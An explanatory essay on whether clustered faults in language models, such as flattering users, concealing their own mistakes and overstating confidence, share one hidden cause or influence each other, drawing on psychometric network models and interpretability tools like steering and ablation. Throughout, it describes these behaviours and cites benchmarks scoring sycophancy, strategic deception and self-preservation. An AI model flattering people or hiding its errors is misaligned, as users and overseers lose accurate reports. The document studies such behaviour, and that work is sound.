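# Using interventions inside neural networks to test whether a trait has one common cause or is a network of linked behaviours

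## Two explanations of a trait, and the tools for testing them

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have habits that tend to occur together. Suppose a team tests one model in several thousand conversations and finds that it sometimes flatters the user, fails to mention its own mistakes, or claims more confidence than its accuracy supports. Flattery appears in 20% of the conversations and unmentioned mistakes in 10%. If the two were unrelated, both would appear in about 2% of conversations, but the team finds both in 6%. Overconfidence also occurs with them more often than chance would predict. Most people would name such a cluster ("sycophancy", say) and treat it as a trait of the model, but naming it doesn't explain what causes these behaviours to occur together.

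One answer, the latent-cause account, is that the behaviours covary because one underlying variable influences all of them. The variable is called latent because nobody observes it directly. It might be something like a tendency to seek the user's approval, which is stronger in some conversations than in others. When it is strong, all three faults become more likely, but flattery itself has no effect on whether the model hides its mistakes. A behaviour's loading is how strongly it responds to the variable.

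The network account denies that there is any shared cause. It holds that the behaviours covary because they influence one another directly. Language models have an obvious route for this, since a model writes its answer piece by piece and everything it has written so far becomes input for the next piece. An answer that opens by calling the user's plan brilliant fits badly with an admission, three sentences later, that the plan rests on the model's own arithmetic error, so the admission becomes less likely. In the vocabulary of this account each behaviour is a node and each direct influence is an edge. (The "network" here is the web of behaviours, which is a different thing from the neural network that produces them.)

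The two accounts differ on what happens when an engineer reduces one behaviour. Suppose the engineer stops a model's flattery and changes nothing else. On the latent-cause account, the model will keep hiding mistakes as often as before, because the common cause has not changed. To reduce all the behaviours at once, the engineer would have to lower the cause itself, and each behaviour should then fall in proportion to its loading. On the network account, the model should also hide mistakes less often, to the extent that flattery was causing it to hide them, and it may become less overconfident too.

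The words "and changes nothing else" matter because retraining a model against flattery could also lower a common cause, and then all three faults would improve whichever account is right. Philosophers of causation call an intervention that changes more than its target "fat-handed".

Researchers have measured clusters like the one in the invented model with three faults. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, strategic deception and acceptance of correction, and had another model score the answers. Of the correlations between behaviours, 95.3% were positive, with a mean of 0.54. One statistical component accounted for 60.2% of the variance, and the next largest for 7.8%. Only self-preservation loaded negatively on the main component, and its loading was small (−0.113).

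These correlations compare one model with another. A model that does well on honesty tends to do well on resisting manipulation, but the correlations don't show that the behaviours rise and fall together from one conversation to the next within a single model. Petrova and Burden also concede that developers may simply apply similar training to many objectives at once, and they find that an index of general capability accounts for about half of the variance in the general score. Evidence from within one family of models is weaker. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found a correlation of 0.40 between sycophancy and untruthfulness. But one judge model gave both scores in a single call, and 94% of the truthfulness scores were at the bottom of the scale, so the judge may have produced some of the correlation.

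### Where the two accounts come from

Both accounts are older than language models. *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"* (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022) traces the first to the psychologist Charles Spearman. In 1904 Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. In 1927 he proposed that the test scores arise from a general factor, *g*, a stable trait that can't be observed directly. He thought of it as a kind of mental energy.

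Later researchers suggested processing speed, working memory and brain size in its place. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) reports that none of these has won general acceptance as the single cause of *g*. It describes *g* as well established as a summary of the correlations, but says that whether *g* corresponds to a real quantity in the head is much more controversial. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. If several mediocre thermometers agree, the common factor in their readings is temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also summarises many correlated numbers, but it causes none of them.

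The 2006 paper offered a rival explanation, mutualism, in which abilities strengthen one another as a child develops. Better short-term memory helps a child to work out better strategies, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. The paper's analogy is a set of lakes. If the lakes with cleaner water also have more fish and more plants, a statistician can extract a general factor of lake quality, yet biologists would explain the pattern by interactions within each lake and would feel no need for a "lake energy". The model borrows its equation from population biology:

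dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ  (summing over every j other than i)

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ its growth rate, and Kᵢ the ceiling it would reach unaided. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The first term describes growth that levels off, and the second adds the help from other abilities. The abilities' starting levels are uncorrelated, as are their ceilings, so the model contains no single source of differences between people. The positive manifold still appears when the values of M are mostly positive. In one special case, the model implies exactly the same covariances as a single general factor, so choosing between the two accounts requires more than correlations.

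Some data on human development favour mutualism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested 566 people aged 14 to 25 twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary, which *g* theory does not predict. However, the study did not intervene on vocabulary, so an unmeasured factor could have driven both.

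Thorndike and Thomson proposed a third explanation early in the twentieth century. On their sampling theory, each test draws on many small mental processes, and two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same ones. This requires neither a single common cause nor any influence of one ability on another. Two behaviours of a language model could likewise correlate because they rely on some of the same internal components.

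Robinaugh, Hoekstra and colleagues (2019) date the first statement of the network idea in psychiatry to 2008. Borsboom (2017), in *A network theory of mental disorders*, starts with a case that has a clear common cause. A lung tumour makes a patient cough blood, feel chest pain and run short of breath, and all three symptoms wane when doctors destroy the tumour. Psychiatry has found hardly any such causes, and Borsboom suggests that most mental disorders have none and that their symptoms cause one another instead. For example, a person who believes that others can read his mind becomes suspicious and avoids company, so he loses contact with people who might have corrected the belief.

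Borsboom considers two symptoms causally linked if an intervention that changed the state of one would change the probabilities of the other. He sorts treatments by whether they act on a symptom directly (a drug that suppresses a delusion), on an outside trigger (getting the patient to stop taking the drugs that set the delusion off), or on the connection between symptoms (therapy that teaches the patient to go out even when the delusion is present). The rough counterparts in a language model are suppressing one behaviour, changing the prompt, and breaking the influence of one behaviour on another. His theory also predicts that, if the links are strong enough, the symptoms keep each other going after the original trigger has gone.

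Critics have questioned the evidence for the links. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* notes that the case for them relies on the intuition that, for example, insomnia leads to fatigue, and that intuition may be a poor guide to causation. Guyon, Falissard and Kop (2017), in *Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology*, reject having to choose between the two approaches and treat them as complementary. It seems quite possible that a real trait has both a shared cause and some direct links, in which case an experiment would have to estimate how much each contributes.

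### Inside a neural network

A language model contains two kinds of numbers. Its *weights*, usually billions of them, are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its *activations* are the intermediate results it computes from a particular text, so they change with every word. The model computes them in a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer takes the activations from the one below and adds to them.

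At a given layer and word, the activations form a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. We can treat these as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. A *direction* in this space is a particular pattern of change across all the coordinates, and researchers have found that some directions track recognisable properties of the text or the model's behaviour.

A simple way to find the direction for a behaviour is to average a model's activations over examples with the behaviour, do the same for examples without it, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is called a difference-in-means vector. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used this method for three behaviours: praising the user, agreeing with a user's correct claims, and agreeing with a user's false claims (for example, agreeing that 18 − 12 is 5, although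 the model answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer). In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25, the similarity had dropped to about 0.07. The praise direction was nearly unrelated to both throughout.

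Unlike that recipe, a *sparse autoencoder* does not need anyone to decide in advance which behaviour to look for. It is a second neural network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called *features*, from a very large dictionary. Researchers read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "flattering language", but the label is a guess. Any direction or feature proposed as the variable behind several behaviours is a candidate common cause.

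### Five ways to intervene

In *ablation*, researchers remove or neutralise an internal component or direction and observe what changes. To ablate a direction, they subtract the part of the activation that lies along it: h′ = h − (h·u)u, where h is the activation and u is the direction scaled to length one. For example, they might remove a candidate "approval-seeking" direction from every layer and count how often the model still flatters, hides mistakes and overstates its confidence.

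In *activation patching*, the experimenter replaces an internal activation with its value from another run of the model. For example, a model might conceal an error in one conversation and admit it in a nearly identical one. Copying the layer-20 activations from the second conversation into the first shows whether that layer carries the information that causes the difference.

*Steering* adds a chosen vector w to the model's activations h as it runs, giving h′ = h + αw, where α sets the strength. A positive α should increase the behaviour and a negative α should decrease it. Vennemeyer and colleagues reasoned that if one mechanism produced several sycophantic behaviours, steering along one direction should change them all. When they added the vector for false agreement, false agreement rose, while praise and genuine agreement barely changed.

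This counts against a single mechanism for all sycophancy. It also does not support a direct edge from false agreement to praise, since such an edge should have raised praise as well. But it is limited evidence on the present question, because there was no natural clustering for either account to explain. The experimenters built examples in which praise and correctness varied independently, and the unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim.

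Ablation, patching and steering do not change the weights, and their effects end when the experimenter stops intervening. A *localized edit* is a lasting change to a small, chosen set of weights, meant to alter one behaviour. For example, an engineer could adjust part of one layer so that the model no longer opens its answers with praise, and then check whether it also admits more mistakes.

*Further training of copies* is the least precise of the five tools and the closest to what developers do in practice. The experimenter duplicates the model and trains only the duplicate, called the fine-tuned copy. For example, the experimenter might train a copy on hundreds of plain, unflattering answers, then compare its confidence with the original's on questions unrelated to flattery. Training can change any of the weights, so the experimenter has much less control over what changes inside the copy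 than over what it is trained on.

### What psychology cannot do

Van der Maas and colleagues wrote in 2006 that researchers should ideally demonstrate mutual influence between abilities by experiment. This is hard with people, because a psychologist who trains a child's vocabulary can't observe the same child without the training. The psychologist has to compare groups of different children and hope that the differences average out. Because a model is a file, researchers can make any number of exact copies, change one, and attribute any systematic difference to that change.

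Runs are also repeatable. A model without a memory feature starts every conversation from the same state, whereas a patient interviewed twice remembers the first interview. If the experimenter also fixes the random choices used to pick words, the same input gives the same output, apart from small numerical differences between computers. The experimenter can then replay one conversation a thousand times, changing a single internal quantity each time.

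The third advantage is direct access to the internal state. Spearman had to infer *g* from test scores, and Borsboom's patients report their symptoms. A researcher with a model's weights can read every activation, and sometimes finds differences that don't show in the model's behaviour. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three supposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text of the answers identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but from layer 14 onward the activations for the three modes separated perfectly. Only an intervention can establish whether the model uses this difference when it writes its answer.

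Most of the operations above require access to a model's weights, which only the developer has if the model is proprietary. Outside researchers mostly work on open models, but the five highest-scoring models in Petrova and Burden's ranking are all proprietary.

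## Why correlations alone cannot decide

Van der Maas and colleagues found a special case in which abilities that strengthen one another have exactly the covariances that a general factor would produce. The result is stronger for behaviours that are either present or absent. Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016), in *Network Psychometrics*, show that a standard network model and a standard hidden-variable model can assign the same probability to every possible combination of behaviours. When they do, collecting more conversations won't help distinguish the two models. The proof rests on a single integral and also shows how to construct the hidden variable from the behaviours themselves.

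### The network account as a probability model

The network model in question is the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnetism. Each particle in a piece of iron points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours, and enough local alignment turns the whole piece into a magnet. To apply the model to behaviours, write xᵢ = +1 if behaviour i appears in a conversation and xᵢ = −1 if it doesn't. The probability of a whole pattern x is then

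P(x) = (1/Z) exp( Σᵢ τᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ ωᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ )

τᵢ is a bias, which makes behaviour i more or less common regardless of the values of the others. ωᵢⱼ is the coupling between behaviours i and j. The product xᵢxⱼ is +1 when the two match and −1 when they differ, so a positive coupling favours patterns in which they match. A coupling of zero means the network has no edge between them. Z is the sum of the exponential over all patterns, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

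The same formula gives the chance of one behaviour when the others are known:

P(xᵢ = +1 | the others) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(τᵢ + Σⱼ ωᵢⱼxⱼ)))

Each behaviour therefore depends only on its own bias and on the behaviours that share an edge with it. The couplings are symmetric, so flattery affects concealment as strongly as concealment affects flattery. This symmetry is an idealisation for a language model, which writes its sentences in order, so that earlier ones can influence later ones but not the reverse.

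In this version of the invented example, the three faults (flattery, unmentioned mistakes and overconfidence) each have a bias of zero, and every pair has a coupling of 0.5. There are eight possible patterns of faults.

| Faults present | Number of patterns | x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ | Exponential of half that sum | Probability of each pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 3 | 4.482 | 0.356 |
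| Two | 3 | −1 | 0.607 | 0.048 |
| One | 3 | −1 | 0.607 | 0.048 |
| None | 1 | 3 | 4.482 | 0.356 |

The exponentials of the eight patterns sum to Z = 12.603. Each fault appears in half of all conversations. Any two faults are both present or both absent with probability 0.8075 and differ with probability 0.1925, so their correlation is 0.8075 − 0.1925 = 0.615. Flattery appears with probability 0.88 in conversations that contain both of the other faults and 0.12 in conversations that contain neither.

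The values of the couplings depend on how the analyst codes the behaviours. *Interpreting the Ising Model* (2021) explains that many psychologists use 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, and that either version can be converted into the other, but the parameters then have different interpretations and the models imply different dynamics. In the example, the 0/1 version needs couplings of 2 and biases of −2 to give the same eight probabilities. Under the 0/1 coding, an absent fault has no effect on the others, whereas under the ±1 coding it makes them less likely.

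### The latent-cause account as a probability model

Item response models come from educational testing, where the hidden variable θ is a pupil's ability and each xᵢ records whether the pupil answered question i correctly. For a language model, θ could be how strongly it seeks approval in a given conversation. The usual form is a logistic curve:

P(xᵢ = +1 | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)))

Here bᵢ is the level of θ at which behaviour i has an even chance of appearing. The slope aᵢ measures how sharply the behaviour responds to θ, so it is the loading for a yes/no behaviour. If all the slopes are equal, this is the Rasch model.

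The model also assumes local independence: among conversations with the same θ, the behaviours are unrelated. The correlation between them disappears once their common cause is held fixed, which philosophers call screening off. To get the probability of a pattern across all conversations, we multiply the separate probabilities at each value of θ and average over the distribution f(θ):

P(x) = ∫ f(θ) P(x₁ | θ) P(x₂ | θ) P(x₃ | θ) dθ

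In this formula, no behaviour affects another. Researchers usually assume that f is a normal distribution, but a common cause doesn't require this, and the equivalence depends on choosing a different distribution.

### Turning one model into the other

Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, credit the main step to the mathematician Mark Kac, who used it in lectures at Brandeis University. Kac noticed that an integral can replace the exponential of a square:

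exp(b²/2) = ∫ φ(θ) exp(bθ) dθ, where φ(θ) = exp(−θ²/2)/√(2π)

If we draw θ from a standard normal distribution, the average value of exp(bθ) is exp(b²/2). The variable b is squared in exp(b²/2) but appears only to the first power in exp(bθ).

To use this we need a square, and the three-fault network contains one. Let s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Each xᵢ² equals 1, so

s² = 3 + 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)

The exponent of the network model, 0.5(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃), is therefore s²/4 − 3/4. The constant −3/4 is the same for every pattern and cancels against Z, so P(x) is proportional to exp(s²/4). Now apply Kac's identity with b = s/√2:

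exp(s²/4) = ∫ φ(θ) exp(sθ/√2) dθ = ∫ φ(θ) exp(x₁θ/√2) exp(x₂θ/√2) exp(x₃θ/√2) dθ

Three separate factors, one for each fault, replace the products x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃, and these factors share only θ.

The factors are not yet probabilities, because the values for xᵢ = +1 and xᵢ = −1 don't add up to one. Dividing each factor by c(θ) = exp(θ/√2) + exp(−θ/√2) corrects this and gives

P(xᵢ = +1 | θ) = exp(θ/√2)/c(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.414 θ))

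This is a Rasch model with slope √2, or 1.414, and an even chance at θ = 0. To compensate for the three divisions we multiply φ(θ) by c(θ) cubed, which yields the distribution of the hidden variable:

f(θ) = φ(θ) c(θ)³ / 26.68

The number 26.68 is the sum of exp(s²/4) over the eight patterns. With this slope and this f, the hidden-variable model reproduces the probabilities in the table exactly, 0.356 for each of the two uniform patterns and 0.048 for each of the other six, even though no fault in the model directly influences another.

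The distribution f has two peaks, near θ = −1.82 and θ = +1.82, so it is not normal. Between the peaks, the density falls from 0.169 to 0.120. f is a mixture of four normal curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. Two are centred at ±2.12 with a weight of 0.356 each, and the other two are centred at ±0.71 with a weight of 0.144 each. On this account, most conversations fall into a high-θ group or a low-θ group.

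The implausibility of the two peaks is not enough to reject the common cause, because an ordinary bell curve with a suitably chosen slope can produce the same eight probabilities. Those probabilities depend on only one free number, since the two uniform patterns are equally likely and so are the other six. A larger set of behaviours would give more information about the shape of f.

The mixture also gives the recipe mentioned earlier. Suppose the faults influence one another and the model contains no common cause. For each conversation, an analyst can add up the three x values, divide by √2, and add a random number from a standard normal distribution. The result has exactly the distribution f, and among conversations with the same result the three faults are independent. The result therefore screens off every correlation between the faults, but it caused none of them, because the analyst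 computed it from them afterwards. Epskamp and colleagues accordingly describe the hidden variables of a network as epiphenomena, and consider it an unjustified reification to treat them as causes. A candidate common cause inside a neural network can therefore pass a screening-off test without being a cause at all.

### How many hidden variables a network needs

One hidden variable was enough in the example because the exponent contained a single square. For other networks, the number of hidden variables needed depends on the couplings, which can be written in a square table Ω with ωᵢⱼ in row i and column j. The diagonal entries can take any value because they multiply xᵢ², which is always 1, so changing them does not change any probability.

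The table has rank one if, for some choice of diagonal, a single list of numbers a₁, a₂, … satisfies ωᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ for every pair. In the example every aᵢ is 0.707. If one list is not enough, we can write the couplings as a sum of such products, with one list for each term:

ωᵢⱼ = Σᵣ aᵢᵣaⱼᵣ

Each list contributes one squared sum to the exponent, and Kac's identity turns each squared sum into one hidden variable, so the number of hidden variables equals the rank of Ω. Behaviour i responds to hidden variable r with slope 2aᵢᵣ. In practice, analysts find the lists by an eigenvalue decomposition of Ω, in which each positive eigenvalue gives one list.

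Epskamp and colleagues give an example of a network that needs two hidden variables. Its three nodes form a chain, with couplings of 0.5 between neighbours and no edge between the first and third nodes. With only one hidden variable, the nodes' loadings would have to satisfy a₁a₃ = 0, so a₁ or a₃ would be zero, which would also remove one of the chain's edges. In the equivalent hidden-variable model, all three nodes load positively on one variable (0.841, 1.189 and 0.841), and the other variable contrasts the first node with the third (0.841, 0 and −0.841).

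If three behaviours all encourage one another, one hidden variable can always account for the couplings between them, even when the couplings are unequal. The hidden variable's link to the first behaviour has strength a₁ = √(ω₁₂ω₁₃/ω₂₃), and the other two strengths follow in the same way. With four behaviours, one hidden variable is enough only if ω₁₂ω₃₄, ω₁₃ω₂₄ and ω₁₄ω₂₃ are all equal. Spearman used a similar condition on covariances in 1904 to test his general factor. A study that measures only three positively linked behaviours therefore cannot reject a single common cause from the correlations, however many conversations it includes.

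### A third reading: selection

Kruis and Maris show that the same probabilities can arise without a common cause or any mutual influence. Independent behaviours will be correlated in the researcher's data if they jointly affect some outcome and the researcher sees only the cases in which that outcome occurred. Statisticians call such an outcome a collider.

Suppose the same three faults each appear independently in half of all conversations, so that every pattern has probability 0.125. Suppose also that a research team studies only conversations that users report because they seem consistently good or consistently bad. If users report every conversation with all three faults or none, but only 13.5% of the others, the team receives about 35% of conversations. Among these, the patterns with all three faults and with none have probability 0.356 each, and the other six have probability 0.048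 each. The team therefore sees a correlation of 0.615 between each pair of faults, although the faults are independent across all conversations.

The filter produces this result only if it favours both extremes. If the team discards only conversations with no faults, the correlations become negative. Kruis and Maris prove the equivalence both for networks with equal couplings and for Ising models in general. In the general case, the selection involves one common effect for each hidden variable that the latent-cause version would need.

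Selection is perhaps the easiest of the three readings to rule out for a language model, because the team can generate its own conversations and keep all of them. Researchers can seldom do this with patients or job applicants. Keeping every conversation removes selection by the researcher, but it does not separate the other two readings.

Kruis and Maris conclude that there is one model, with three interpretations that different fields developed separately. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* (2021) argues instead that the accounts make different causal claims even when they assign the same probabilities, and so predict different effects of an intervention. This seems right, because Kac's identity relates two descriptions of an undisturbed system and does not determine how that system responds to an intervention.

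### Where the equivalence stops

The equivalence holds between broad classes of models. Every Ising network of p behaviours has an equivalent hidden-variable model, but that model may need as many as p − 1 hidden variables, which nobody who proposes a common cause has in mind. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* gives the example of a network with four nodes and four of the six possible edges. The equivalent model has three factors, whose loadings must satisfy complicated proportionality rules that nobody would expect from a theory of traits.

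People who believe in a common cause usually mean one cause, or a few, so they expect a coupling table of low rank. Those who favour a network usually expect a sparse table, in which many pairs of behaviours have no edge. These restrictions conflict because each coupling in a rank-one table is a product aᵢaⱼ, which is zero only if one of the two behaviours has no connection to the common cause. A sparse network therefore differs from every one-factor model, and researchers can in principle use data to tell them apart.

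Epskamp and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two simulated datasets, each with 500 cases and ten yes/no items. They generated one from two correlated factors and the other from a sparse network, then estimated the couplings between items in both. The factor data gave two clusters of connected items and two dominant eigenvalues, while the network data gave a sparse pattern with no dominant eigenvalue.

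The choice of estimation method can bias the answer. Many researchers use the lasso, which sets small couplings to exactly zero and works well if the true network is sparse. But it also tends to remove couplings when the true cause is a single factor, so a sparse estimated network is weak evidence for the network account.

### Three predictions and a test

For measures on a continuous scale, such as a judge's rating of how flattering an answer is, the one-factor model is simpler. *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* (2020) gives it as Xᵢ = λᵢη + eᵢ, where η is the hidden variable, λᵢ is the loading and eᵢ is an error specific to that measure. If all the variables have a variance of one, the correlation between two measures is the product of their loadings, λᵢλⱼ.

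The predictions concern partial correlations. A partial correlation is what remains of the link between two measures after an analyst statistically removes whatever the other measures can predict. With one other measure z, the formula is

ρᵢⱼ·z = (ρᵢⱼ − ρᵢzρⱼz) / √((1 − ρᵢz²)(1 − ρⱼz²))

Substituting products of loadings turns the numerator into λᵢλⱼ(1 − λz²), and three predictions follow for a one-factor model.

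With a single common cause, the partial correlation between two measures can't be zero unless a loading is 0, 1 or −1. If three measures each have a loading of 0.8, each correlation is 0.64 and each partial correlation is 0.39. Controlling for the other measures never removes all of the common cause's effect, because those measures contain error. By contrast, in a chain where i influences z and z influences j, the partial correlation between i and j controlling for z is exactly zero.

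If three behaviours are correlated only because they share one cause, holding the third constant cannot reverse the sign of the correlation between the other two, since 1 − λz² is positive, where λz is the third behaviour's loading on the common cause. In a network of linked behaviours, the sign can reverse. Suppose flattery and overconfidence correlate at only 0.1, but each promotes concealment and correlates with it at 0.6. With concealment held constant, the correlation between flattery and overconfidence is −0.41, because if a conversation contains concealment without much flattery, overconfidence is the more likely explanation.

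Finally, with one factor, the partial correlation can't be stronger than the plain one. The two terms under the square root become 1 − λᵢ²λz² and 1 − λⱼ²λz². Both are larger than 1 − λz², so the denominator is too, and the result is closer to zero than λᵢλⱼ. A network can produce correlations of 0.3, 0.4 and −0.4, in which case the pair correlated at 0.3 has a partial correlation of 0.55. *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations* (van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp, 2016) proves the one-factor result for any number of measures.

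*Latent Variable Models and Networks* bases its test on the predictions about sign and strength. It leaves out the prediction about zero because partial correlations in a sample are almost never exactly zero, and a one-factor model can produce values very close to zero. For example, if ten measures all load at 0.8, the formula that van Bork and colleagues derived gives partial correlations of only 0.10.

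The analyst first calculates the proportion of pairs of behaviours whose partial correlation has the wrong sign or is too strong for a one-factor model. Sampling error will produce some of these pairs even if there is only one factor. To estimate how many to expect under each model, the analyst fits the best one-factor model and the best sparse network to the data, simulates 1,000 datasets of the same size from each, and recalculates the proportion in every simulated dataset. The analyst then chooses the model that produces the observed proportion more often.

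In simulations with ten variables and networks containing half of the possible edges, the test correctly identified a network in 43% of cases with 200 observations, 83% with 500 and 94% with 2,000. It correctly identified a one-factor model in 80% to 90% of cases at every sample size. With five variables, it correctly identified a network in only 61% of cases, even with 2,000 observations, and the paper advises against using the test on so few variables.

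The paper then applies the test to 414 people's answers to a nine-item procrastination questionnaire. Earlier studies had concluded that a single dimension underlies the items. The observed proportion of violating pairs was about twelve times as likely under the best sparse network (probability 0.246) as under the best one-factor model (0.020). Three items use reversed wording, which can create a spurious second factor, but the network also outperformed a model with a separate factor for those items.

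### What the test leaves open about causes

The procrastination result counts against the model in which a single factor explains everything, but it gives much less support to the claim that procrastination consists of habits that cause one another. Several hidden causes can also produce partial correlations of zero, for instance when they are unrelated or when some items depend on more than one of them. A real common cause combined with one or two direct links could violate the single-factor model's predictions too. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* concedes that the better-fitting of two models may still be entirely wrong.

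A result favouring one factor is no more conclusive. The network of three faults, with all its couplings at 0.5, meets all three predictions. Its partial correlations are 0.38, which is positive and weaker than the raw correlations of 0.615. The test compares one factor with *sparse* networks, and a dense network with nearly equal couplings will look like a single factor. A dense network is quite plausible in a language model, because every sentence already written can affect everything after it.

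Measuring only once can also miss a second factor. *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects* (2020) considers two hidden factors, one of which influences the other over time. Once the system has settled down, data from a single round of measurement will fit a one-factor model. Evidence of one factor in such data therefore doesn't rule out two causally related factors, although evidence of several factors still counts against there being just one.

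Even if a sparse network is the right description, its edges have no direction. An edge between flattery and concealment might mean that flattery leads to concealment, that concealment leads to flattery, or that an unmeasured variable causes both. These possibilities have different consequences for a developer who plans to train flattery away.

Petrova and Burden scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, which is too few models to compute ordinary partial correlations between two behaviours given the other 35. Conversations with a single model are much easier to collect. An Ising model of 37 behaviours has 37 biases and 666 couplings, and by a rule of thumb that Epskamp and colleagues cite, about 2,100 conversations would be enough to estimate them. A team could generate those quickly and estimate every coupling reasonably well, but the team still wouldn't know whether the couplings reflect direct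 influence or a shared cause.

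## Deciding what counts as a behaviour, a link and a case

A team can solve the shortage of data by treating each conversation with one model as a case, instead of each model. But this changes the question from why some models have more faults than others to why one model flatters and hides mistakes in some conversations but not others. The two questions can have different answers, so the team has to decide what counts as a case before it intervenes.

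### The same two behaviours at different levels

A case might be one conversation with a fixed model, one turn within a conversation, or a whole model. The models might be checkpoints (versions saved at successive stages of training), fine-tuned copies of one original, or unrelated models from different companies.

Suppose model A flatters in 10% of its conversations and hides mistakes in 10%, while model B does each in 90%. Within each model the two faults are unrelated, so they occur together in 1% of A's conversations and 81% of B's. Pooling equal numbers of conversations from A and B gives a correlation of 0.64, all of it due to the difference between the models. Behaviours can also be correlated within a model but not across models. In the earlier example of a single model that flatters in 20% of conversations, hides mistakes in 10% and does both in 6%, the correlation is 0.33. But if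 ten companies all sold models with exactly those rates, there would be no differences between models to correlate.

Prompts create a similar problem within one model. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) studied whether the length of a model's written working predicts a correct answer. Hard questions may need longer working and also produce more errors, so a raw correlation could reflect only the difficulty of the questions. To control for this, they had each of ten models answer every question 16 times and subtracted the question's average from each value. Within the same question, shorter working was associated with higher accuracy in most models.

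A study of faults could use the same method. A nervous user who shares a first novel may provoke both flattery and concealment through separate routes inside the model. Subtracting each prompt's average removes this source of correlation, and the remaining variation comes from the random choice of words. The same model given the same prompt starts with the same activations, so an internal variable can differ between two runs only after their wording has diverged. Between runs of the same prompt, even a common cause varies only because of text the model has already written.

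A team can also vary the character the model plays. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) measured the correlation between the agreeableness and sycophancy of role-played personas in each of 13 models. The correlation was 0.85 in OLMo 3 7B, 0.01 in Qwen 3 0.6B and −0.29 in Yi 6B Chat. *EigenBench* (2025), which scores models on how well they follow a set of values, combined five models with five persona prompts. The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores, and the model explained 21%. A study that gave every model the same neutral prompt would miss most of that variation.

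### Differences among people and changes within a person

*Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) uses typing to show that a relationship within one person can differ from the relationship across people. People make more errors when an experimenter forces them to type faster, but fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones because skilled typists are both faster and more accurate.

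Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, restates an argument he first published in 2004. Psychological data can cover many people on one occasion or one person over many occasions. If the data are normally distributed, results from one kind carry over to the other only if the process is *ergodic*. This means that each person's process must be stable over time, with a constant average and no cycles, and that everyone must follow exactly the same model, with the same number of factors and the same loadings. Learning and development violate the stability condition, so Molenaar expects most central psychological processes to be non-ergodic.

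A frozen model meets the stability condition unusually well, provided that each conversation starts afresh and the mix of prompts doesn't change. Stability is much less likely across the turns of one conversation, where the context keeps growing, or across checkpoints, where the weights change. Cases that are different models don't meet the requirement of a single shared process. If Petrova and Burden's 24 models had all followed the same process, their average scores would have differed only by chance.

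Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, describe simulations in which each person had a different structure, with one factor, two factors and so on. A statistical model with one or two factors still fitted the differences among people very well. A dominant component across language models, such as Petrova and Burden's, could likewise come from models whose internal organisation differs quite a lot from one another's.

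Borsboom and his co-authors conclude that a hidden variable can explain why Einstein scores higher than John on an intelligence test without explaining how Einstein solved any item. They argue that "If Einstein had been less intelligent" really compares Einstein with other people. Height is different, because platform shoes would make Einstein taller and let him reach the same shelves as a taller man. Weinberger objected in 2015 that any latent variable that is a cause must act within the individual, and Borsboom's reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits him with stating the strong assumptions behind such models. For a language model, experiments can partly address the dispute. Steering can move one model along a proposed dimension, as platform shoes do for height, and researchers can check whether the model then behaves like one that naturally scores higher.

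The 2003 paper calls a construct "locally homogeneous" if the same dimension describes both the differences among people and the changes within each person, as might be true of anxiety. It calls a trait "locally irrelevant" if the trait distinguishes people but is too stable within each person to explain how that person varies. Approval-seeking could be locally irrelevant in language models. It might explain why model B flatters more than model A, yet be constant across A's conversations, in which case it can't explain why A's faults cluster.

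### What a direct link could physically be

A model computes each word in one pass through its layers. Within a pass, a link could consist of a feature in layer 15 strengthening one in layer 25. Influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so two features in the same layer can't affect each other at that word. Flattery and concealment are properties of finished text, so the nodes within a pass are internal precursors of behaviours. The researcher has to show separately that each precursor produces its behaviour.

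Over a longer answer or several turns, one behaviour can also affect another through the text the model has already written. For example, when Feng and colleagues deleted abandoned attempts from a model's working, its accuracy improved. The model also reuses activations from earlier words, but these depend only on the text and the weights, so rewriting the text changes them too.

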